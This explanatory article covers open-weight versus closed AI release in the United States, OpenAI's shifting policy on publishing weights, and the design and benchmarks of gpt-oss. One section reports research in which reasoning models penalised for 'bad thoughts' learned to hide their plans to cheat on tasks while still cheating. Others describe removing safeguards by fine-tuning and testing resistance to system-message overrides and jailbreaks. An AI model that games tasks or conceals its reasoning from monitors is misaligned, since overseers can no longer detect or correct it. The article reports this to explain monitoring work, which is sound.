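# Open-weight and closed release of AI models in the United States, and OpenAI's gpt-oss

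## What does it mean to publish a model's weights instead of selling access?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and together with its code they are enough to run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with partners. Everyone else uses the model through an application, such as a chatbot, or through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Some American companies release both kinds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells access to its main models, and on 5 August 2025 it also published the weights of two language models under the name gpt-oss.

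A developer that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it, refuse some customers, change the model or shut it down. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets most of those powers.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

To run a language model, software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Engineers call this inference. The code for it is fairly short, and much of it is public. A good model differs from a useless one of the same design almost entirely in the values of its weights.

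Training sets those values. The developer's computers process trillions of tokens and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. For leading models this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the science. Someone who downloads the finished weights doesn't have to pay for that training.

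Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A chat model learns to refuse dangerous requests largely in the developer's own late rounds of training, and further training on examples of compliance can undo this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken safeguards by accident.

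Some modifications need no new data. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed three in a 2024 report on open weights: quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely; pruning, which removes some weights; and merging, which combines several models into one. A model with 20 billion weights takes up about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 10 gigabytes at four bits, so quantisation can make it small enough to fit on a desktop machine. A model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a published one is a derivative, and its maker can publish it in turn.

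### One request, two routes

Suppose a clinic buys access to a closed OpenAI model to summarise a patient's notes. The clinic's software sends the notes over the internet to OpenAI's servers, with a key that identifies the clinic's account. The servers run the model and send back the summary.

OpenAI therefore handles the notes. According to its customer documentation, *Your data*, the company does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain both the prompt and the response. The clinic can apply for Zero Data Retention, which leaves the content out of those logs, but OpenAI has to approve the application. The exceptions include images that OpenAI's scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold Zero Data Retention from particular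 customers for particular models.

Logs have a safety purpose. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious misuse shows up only across many requests, as when someone probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads the work over several accounts. The company announced an automated system that would look for such patterns and tell its staff the category and severity of an alert without showing them the underlying text. Only a company that handles users' requests to the model can attempt this kind of monitoring.

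That position also gives OpenAI several ways to refuse service. The model may decline the request because of its training, a separate filter may block the prompt or the answer, and the company can suspend the account. OpenAI supplies the computing and recovers the cost through the clinic's fees. If OpenAI finds a flaw in the model, it can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

Now suppose the clinic downloads an open-weight model instead. Its technicians fetch the files from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and load them onto a computer in the building. The notes stay on that computer. The developer can't see the request or know that anyone made it, and only the clinic can keep a log. The model may still refuse the request, because its trained behavior comes with the weights, but the clinic can fine-tune that behavior away. It can also turn off any separate filter. The developer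 can publish a corrected version later but can't make the clinic install it.

The clinic now pays for the computing, which is a real obstacle. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, so someone who is allowed to download one may not be able to use it. Many users rent machines instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where a downloaded model can run: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models.

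Open weights let the clinic keep its notes private by running the model itself. If it uses a specialised host instead, much of the closed arrangement comes back. The notes leave the building, and the host knows which model it is running and can log or refuse requests. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such hosts to do some monitoring. The clinic can still take the same weights to another host, but it has to trust whichever host it uses with its data. Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a host with more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that one breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*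 (2026) reports that the software company Notion then disclosed that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

### Degrees of release

Solaiman described six levels of openness for AI systems, from those that nobody outside the developer can access to those with every component public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. Five levels cover most of what matters for American policy and business.

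| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use through an application or API, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Midjourney v7, Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Access for selected partners | Use of the model, or a copy of the weights, for people whom the developer has vetted | Meta's first LLaMA model, at its release in 2023 |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | A download, with conditions on use or redistribution | Meta's Llama 4 |
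| Weights under a permissive licence | A download, with very few conditions | gpt-oss |
| Weights with training data and code | What a researcher needs to study how the model came about and to build a similar one | OLMo, Pythia |

The arrangement in the second row is the least stable, at least where partners receive the weights themselves. Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but the weights were circulating online within weeks. Weights can also leak when a developer holds them back for a first stage. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

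A licence is a weaker barrier than either. It sets out what a downloader may do, and some developers use it to forbid harmful applications or competition with their own products. A large company with lawyers will probably comply, but someone planning a crime will not, and the developer cannot see what happens on that person's computer. NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. Their legal basis is also uncertain, because it is not settled whether copyright covers model weights. A permissive licence avoids most of these problems because it imposes few conditions. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including for profit, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notices.

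### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagrees. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the right materials, so the developer must also supply:

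- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item is a compromise. Developers must share the data they legally can, but they may describe the rest instead. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records. A hospital could read a full description of another institution's private dataset and assemble its own with the same structure. Critics wanted developers to share all of the data because, they argued, nobody can properly reproduce or audit a model without it. The organisation replied that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

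Even the softer standard excludes most well-known open-weight models. When volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them built by research groups. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration, would probably have passed with a different licence. The organisation stresses that these results came from a trial and are not certifications.

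gpt-oss has no licence problem. What it lacks is the rest of the package: the entry in the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* shows the weights under Apache 2.0 and nothing under training data or training code. This pattern is common. According to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla carry a licence that the organisation approves, which does not show that they meet its definition of open-source AI. Solaiman gives the usual reasons for holding the rest back: competition, intellectual property, privacy and fear of misuse.

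The clinic can run and fine-tune gpt-oss without the missing parts, but a researcher needs them to trace a bias to its origin or to check whether the test questions were already in the training data. "Open-weight" is the more accurate name for such models.

### What a developer can and cannot take back

A company that sells access to a model can later publish the weights, but once people have downloaded them, it cannot delete their copies or reliably prevent further sharing. Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, though not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral released Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. NTIA saw some room for legal pressure on very large or heavily used models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres. Derivatives make a recall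 harder still, because each is a new file that may carry a different name. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights that OpenAI, Meta, Google and many other companies signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

This is why so much of the policy argument is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. NTIA included already public weights in that comparison. This is sensible, since restricting a new model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But it also means that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA also cautioned that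 the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control either, because they could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Attackers have already reached less valuable targets. One of the Fireworks breaches affected what the company called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. A thief who obtained a leading model's weights could remove its safeguards, as the user of an open model can, and would have no reputation or business to protect.

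A competitor can also imitate a closed model without breaking in, by using API access to collect its outputs and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, usually uses a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one. It does not recover the original weights, but it can transfer much of the ability. Developers routinely use distillation themselves, often to make a small, cheap model from a large one of their own. The companies behind the July 2026 letter wanted lawmakers to leave that ordinary practice alone and deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models.

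The more common problem for customers is that the owner of a closed model withdraws it. OpenAI shut down its video generation API on 24 September 2026, and developers whose software relied on it had to find a substitute. Kapoor and colleagues observe that closed developers regularly retire models, and that this has damaged scientific work because nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on a retired model. A researcher who kept a copy of an open model's weights can repeat the experiment years later.

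## Why did OpenAI stop publishing weights, and why did it start again?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, as co-chairs. Its founders praised open-source AI in public but had doubts from the start. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against the company, includes an email exchange from January 2016. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had complained to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his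 email.

Two years later, in January 2018, Andrej Karpathy made a commercial argument for secrecy. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's spending and that if it kept publishing its research, Google could copy every advance for free. That April, OpenAI wrote in its new charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Both of the main reasons for closing had therefore been stated before OpenAI had a language model that anyone would have worried about.

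### GPT-2: withheld, then published in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was the right one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to allow time for a discussion.

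Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions while outside partners studied the biggest ones. In November, before publishing the full weights, OpenAI summarised the findings. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down, already public, scored 6.72, so the final release seemed to add little. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

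The comparison of 6.91 with 6.72 is an early case of reasoning about marginal risk. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), critics at the time thought the whole exercise overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI partly conceded the point in a March 2025 post about its approach to safety. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that "none of it" rested on that belief. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, because it dealt with spam, phishing and fake news, which could become problems without a sudden leap to AGI.

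### GPT-3: the first model for sale

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, its first commercial product, and this time planned no staged release of the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. The revenue would pay for research. The model was so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights, so an API would reach more small businesses. And the company could cut off abusive customers, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

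OpenAI had already made the misuse argument about GPT-2, and it was somewhat stronger for GPT-3, since OpenAI had warned in 2019 that misuse would grow more likely as the generated text became more reliable. The size argument was weaker because, although it applied to the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI could have published a smaller one, as it had with GPT-2. The need for revenue was a new argument, and Altman stated it more bluntly in private.

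That September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, and Musk complained publicly that this was "the opposite of open". Altman texted Musk that Microsoft had received a copy for its own products and that OpenAI could still sell API access to everyone else. He wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the least bad way to get them. Altman was trying to placate a former donor, so his account is not impartial. But his reasoning makes sense, because Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for a licence if OpenAI had published the weights.

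From 2020 onwards, OpenAI withheld the weights of its main line of language models. It still published weights for CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

### The email of October 2022

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's leaders worried that a language model would be next. On 1 October Altman emailed the board about "open source strategy". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the key passage. Altman wanted to build a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

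A start-up that hoped to sell a GPT-3-level model would have had to compete with a free one from the best-known laboratory in the field, and both Altman and the start-up's investors could see this. OpenAI would have given up little. GPT-3 was two years old, and *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes testimony by the former board member Helen Toner that OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to the board that summer.

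Heath also prints text messages from 2022 in which Altman's colleagues discuss the same problem. Sutskever feared that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and would not go far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI. Mira Murati, then a senior executive, wanted to get the technology to as many developers as possible, partly to set standards and partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks merely because Stability was said to be preparing one.

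These messages are the best evidence of motive in this history, because the executives were writing privately to one another. They also bear on OpenAI's 2020 claim that keeping GPT-3 behind an API felt "inherently safer". Two years later its chief executive proposed giving away a model of about the same ability, and the published passage does not mention danger. Perhaps watching customers use GPT-3 for two years had reassured the company, which said in 2024 that it had learned a good deal about misuse from the API.

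The email is limited evidence. Altman described the effect on rivals as what OpenAI thought "in general", he also mentioned wanting a model that people could run locally, and the passage is only part of a longer discussion. OpenAI also did not carry out the plan. It launched ChatGPT that November and soon afterwards got another $10 billion from Microsoft.

### GPT-4 and the case for staying closed

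When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld far more than the weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, Sutskever defended the change and said of the earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely potent, open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and he predicted that everyone would see that within a few years.

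This argument was about future models. A month later, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, and that current models were not yet that capable. Competition is therefore the likelier reason OpenAI kept GPT-4 itself closed. The next year, in a comment to NTIA for its report on open weights, OpenAI (2024) similarly acknowledged that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky".

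The same comment contains a more practical argument for closed models. OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had cut off their access. The companies could have done neither if the weights had been public. An API has this advantage even for a model that could not cause a catastrophe.

In court, Musk gave a different account. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and claimed he did so on the condition that it stay a non-profit and be open source. In January 2026 the judge called the evidence unclear but let the case go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued at trial that OpenAI had abandoned open sourcing after the $10 billion Microsoft deal of 2023, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. But OpenAI had already closed GPT-3 in 2020,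 and Musk's "Yup" of 2016 weakens the claim that openness was a firm condition. No court settled the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public models at what appeared to be a much lower cost. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit at the end of the month, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights. He said the company was discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". In the full answer, which Willison preserved, Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that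 the matter was not the company's highest priority, but people who quote him often omit these qualifications. Fortune (2025) noted that he also conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

Releasing an open-weight model quickly became a higher priority, and on 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he wrote on X that the model would be delayed until later in the summer because the researchers had done something unexpected that needed more time. OpenAI then planned to release it in mid-July, but Altman postponed it again days beforehand without setting a new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that the company wanted to run more safety tests and look again at "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who helped lead OpenAI's research, called the model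 "phenomenal" but pointed out that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

Outsiders could not check either explanation when Altman gave it. The second at least fits the argument OpenAI had used to defend its API for five years, that published weights cannot be taken back.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new closed flagship.

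### Which explanation fits the evidence?

On release day, OpenAI gave its reasons in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It wanted to make AI available to as many people as possible, including small organisations and poorer countries. It also wanted governments to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", and planned to offer the models through OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help governments build AI infrastructure. Finally, it wanted to serve institutions whose data cannot leave the country or go to an outside cloud service.

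The last of these is the easiest to confirm, because an API cannot serve customers who are not allowed to send data to it. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, had made a similar point in April, telling Fortune that an open model would give OpenAI a presence where customers did not want ChatGPT or the API. The release also let competing cloud companies host a new OpenAI language model, whereas GPT-3 and its successors had run only on OpenAI's and Microsoft's systems. These customers' needs explain why the release was useful but not its timing, since such customers had existed for years. OpenAI had listed local use among the benefits of open weights in its 2024 comment, yet it had released no language model they could run themselves since GPT-2.

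Wider access has a similar problem as an explanation, because OpenAI used it in 2020 to argue for the API. But according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, the larger gpt-oss model could run on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip and the smaller one on a laptop. The old objection that hardly anyone could run the weights no longer applied, so OpenAI could reasonably have changed its mind if it cared about access.

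Chinese competition explains the timing much better. Altman's admission came within two weeks of DeepSeek's R1, and the announcement two months after that. Goldman calls the release "clearly a strategic response" to open-source competition, and notes that by August Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models had joined DeepSeek's. OpenAI told reporters that it was simply giving users what they wanted, but that is hard to accept as the whole story. In its own statement, OpenAI argued that the country with the most widely adopted models sets standards for everyone else, and described AI models as "a form of soft power", which in effect presents the competitive motive as a national interest. The 2022 email shows that OpenAI had considered an open language model more than two years before R1, so DeepSeek probably made an existing idea urgent.

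The evidence that Meta prompted the change is weaker. Meta had been releasing capable Llama models since 2023, and for two years OpenAI did not respond with an open-weight language model of its own. Meta may have added to the pressure, but nothing in OpenAI's statements or the released court documents singles it out.

Concern for its reputation is a plausible motive for OpenAI's return to publishing weights, but it is hard to test. The phrase "the wrong side of history" suggests concern about how the company looked, and in early 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit that accused it of betraying its founding ideals. Musk had told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI should "at least change the name". OpenAI had also told NTIA that companies publish weights for "brand" and "recruiting", among other reasons, and recruiting was the reason Sutskever had given for openness in 2016.

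OpenAI said it had designed the models to fit the priorities of the White House's AI Action Plan, which endorsed open weights in July 2025. The plan came out nearly four months after Altman had announced the model, so it cannot have prompted the decision, though OpenAI may have anticipated it. In March, the month of the announcement, OpenAI had told the White House that open versus closed was "a false choice" and that America needed both to promote the "building of AI on American rails." The policy argument probably influenced how OpenAI presented the release more than whether it happened.

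Some also suspect that OpenAI gave away a weaker model to protect its paid ones. There is good evidence that it limited what it gave away. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote before the release that OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components to avoid revealing the techniques behind its closed models. Aleksa Gordic, a former DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that companies in this position try to help developers while removing "any risk to their core business". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary" to its other products, and two days after releasing them OpenAI launched GPT-5, its best model, and kept it behind the API. The 2022 plan was similarly to give away an older level of ability for free and sell the newer one. Protecting paid products could explain why OpenAI held back its best work, but publishing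 nothing would have protected them too, so OpenAI must have had another reason to publish.

In a 2022 email, Altman gave one such reason, which was to make life harder for rivals and their investors. A similar document from 2025 would be the best evidence of OpenAI's motive, but nobody has produced one. Without it, the best test is OpenAI's later releases. If OpenAI mainly wanted to serve customers who must keep their data local, it would update its open models regularly even without pressure from rivals, because those customers would otherwise fall further behind every year. If it mainly wanted to repair its reputation, it could stop after one release. If it mainly wanted to compete, it should release new open models when someone else's free model starts to draw customers or developers away, and those models should be about good enough to win them back. If it was mostly following the government's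 lead, its interest in open models should fade when the government's does.

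## What did OpenAI release in August 2025, and how good was it?

gpt-oss comes in two sizes: gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion. Both handle only text. Both are reasoning models, which means that before answering they generate a chain of thought, a stretch of working in ordinary language that can run to thousands of tokens. The user can set the effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI intended the models for agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and trained them to search the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer supplies.

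A model card is a developer's description of a model's design, tests and known faults. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller one almost ten times fewer. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the larger run would cost about $4 million, compared with hundreds of millions for leading models. Altman, quoted by Fortune, called the release "the result of billions of dollars of research". Both can be right, because gpt-oss reused techniques that OpenAI had developed for its closed models, and the 2.1 million hours exclude that earlier work.

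OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of text, mostly in English, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. The text goes up to June 2024. OpenAI filtered out some harmful material, especially about dangerous biology.

### How 117 billion weights fit on one chip

Each of the larger model's 36 layers has two parts. The first, called attention, relates each token to the tokens before it. The second processes each token separately and holds nearly all of the weights. An ordinary language model uses all of the second part's weights for every token. gpt-oss has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the second part into many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token.

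The larger model has 128 experts in each layer. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert and picks the four with the highest scores. Those four process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, weighted by score. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines which tokens each one processes and nobody assigns them subjects.

The larger model's experts together hold 114.7 billion weights. Each token uses four of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 3.6 billion of those weights. Attention adds about 1 billion, and the final step that turns the result into token probabilities adds 0.6 billion, which gives the 5.1 billion "active" weights that OpenAI advertises. The smaller model has 24 layers of 32 experts and also uses four per layer, so each token uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights. The larger model is more than five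 times the size of the smaller one but does only about 1.4 times as much calculation per token.

This saves computing but not memory, because the model could use any of the experts for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 117 billion weights take up 234 gigabytes, which requires three of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres. OpenAI shrank the weights by quantising them to a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits and adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The weights then take up about 62 gigabytes (117 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8), so the model fits on one chip.

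The actual file is about 65 gigabytes because OpenAI compressed only the experts. Storing the other 2.1 billion weights at 16 bits each would account for the extra three gigabytes almost exactly. The same calculation gives about 14 gigabytes for the smaller model, which OpenAI says can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Quantisation usually reduces accuracy somewhat because it rounds every weight. OpenAI applied it before the last stage of training, when the model learned to reason and use tools, so this training could compensate for some of the rounding.

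### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists what came with the release:

- the finished weights of both models, already compressed;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
- code for running the models on Nvidia and Apple hardware;
- example tools, including a web browser and a Python environment;
- software for "harmony", the message format on which OpenAI trained the models.

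The Apache 2.0 licence covers the weights, and OpenAI added a separate usage policy.

OpenAI did not release the training data, the training code or the base models, which are the versions that existed after the main training on text and before OpenAI taught them to reason, follow instructions and refuse. Researchers like to have a base model because they can compare it with the finished one to see what the later training changed. Without one, anyone who wants a different personality or set of refusals has to override the ones OpenAI trained in. Withholding the data is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full data recipe.

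### Why the chain of thought is visible and unpolished

OpenAI's closed products show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the original. OpenAI can't hide the reasoning of a model whose weights are published, because the user's computer generates every token. It could have trained the gpt-oss models to keep their reasoning tidy and polite, but it chose not to.

Because of its research on monitoring, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on what gpt-oss writes in its chain of thought. A reasoning model that is about to cheat on a task will often write down its plan, and a person or a second model can catch it by reading the chain. But when researchers penalised models for having "bad thoughts", some learned to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI hoped that outside developers would build their own monitors and that researchers would study how well monitoring works.

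In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is instructed not to say the word "5" in any form, and a user asks it to count to five. The model uses "5" and "five" freely in its chain of thought, then answers "1, 2, 3, 4" and "about 4.9". OpenAI warns developers in its model card not to show these chains to their own users without filtering, because they may contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's content rules. Leaving the chain alone removes one known reason for it to be misleading, but doesn't guarantee that it reveals everything behind an answer.

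### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with o3-mini and o4-mini, two of its smaller closed reasoning models, released in January and April 2025. These are the gpt-oss models' results at high effort.

| Test | What it involves | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Graduate-level science questions | 80.1% | 71.5% |
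| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Customer service with a shop's tools | 67.8% | 54.8% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 57.6% | 42.5% |

In its announcement, OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini at contest programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beat it at competition mathematics and health. But in the model card, published the same day, it wrote that the model surpasses o3-mini and "approaches" o4-mini. The card's wording fits the model's multilingual results better. On a version of MMLU in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, o3-mini 80.7% and o4-mini 85.2%. Even so, OpenAI was giving away a model that performed close to one it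 was still selling.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, nearly equals the larger one at mathematics but falls well behind on GPQA and MMLU, which depend more on knowledge. OpenAI thinks the models are good at mathematics because they use very long chains of thought effectively. gpt-oss-20b used an average of more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. Lower reasoning effort gives quicker but less accurate answers. The larger model's score on AIME 2025 without tools falls from 92.5% at high effort to 50.4% at low.

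On HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark, gpt-oss-120b came close to o3, the company's best reasoning model at the time, and clearly beat o4-mini. These results would interest a clinic that wants to keep its patient notes on site, but OpenAI warns that the models are not for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI also published results that were less flattering:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
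|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions): right | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA (facts about people): right | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Obeying the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions in Yoruba | 62.4% | 50.1% | 70.8% |

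The "wrong" rows measure hallucination, which is when a model states something false as if it were true. Without a web browser, gpt-oss-120b got nearly four in five SimpleQA questions wrong and declined to answer only about one in twenty. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models store fewer facts, and pointed out that browsing helps. Browsing is less useful to the customers who most want to run a model locally, since some of them can't connect it to the internet, though they could connect it to their own documents.

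The rows about system messages show how well the models prioritize instructions. Whoever runs the model can give it instructions in a system message, and an application developer can add more. Both take priority over the user's instructions. In one test, the system message forbade the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it write the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, against almost 92% for o4-mini. Both gpt-oss models resisted well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o4-mini did. But a company that relies on a system message to control its chatbot would find gpt-oss less dependable than o4-mini, and OpenAI suggested that such companies fine-tune the model.

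The weakness in Yoruba matters because OpenAI had presented the release partly as a service to poorer countries. Of the 14 languages OpenAI tested, gpt-oss did worst in Yoruba and Swahili, and o3-mini narrowly beat it in both.

### What outside testers found

A day after the release, the testing company Artificial Analysis published its own results. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scored 58 and gpt-oss-20b scored 48. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) put the larger model ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and o3, which agrees with OpenAI's more modest description. It was the best American open-weight model, but two other open-weight models scored higher, with 59 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 and 64 for Alibaba's Qwen3.

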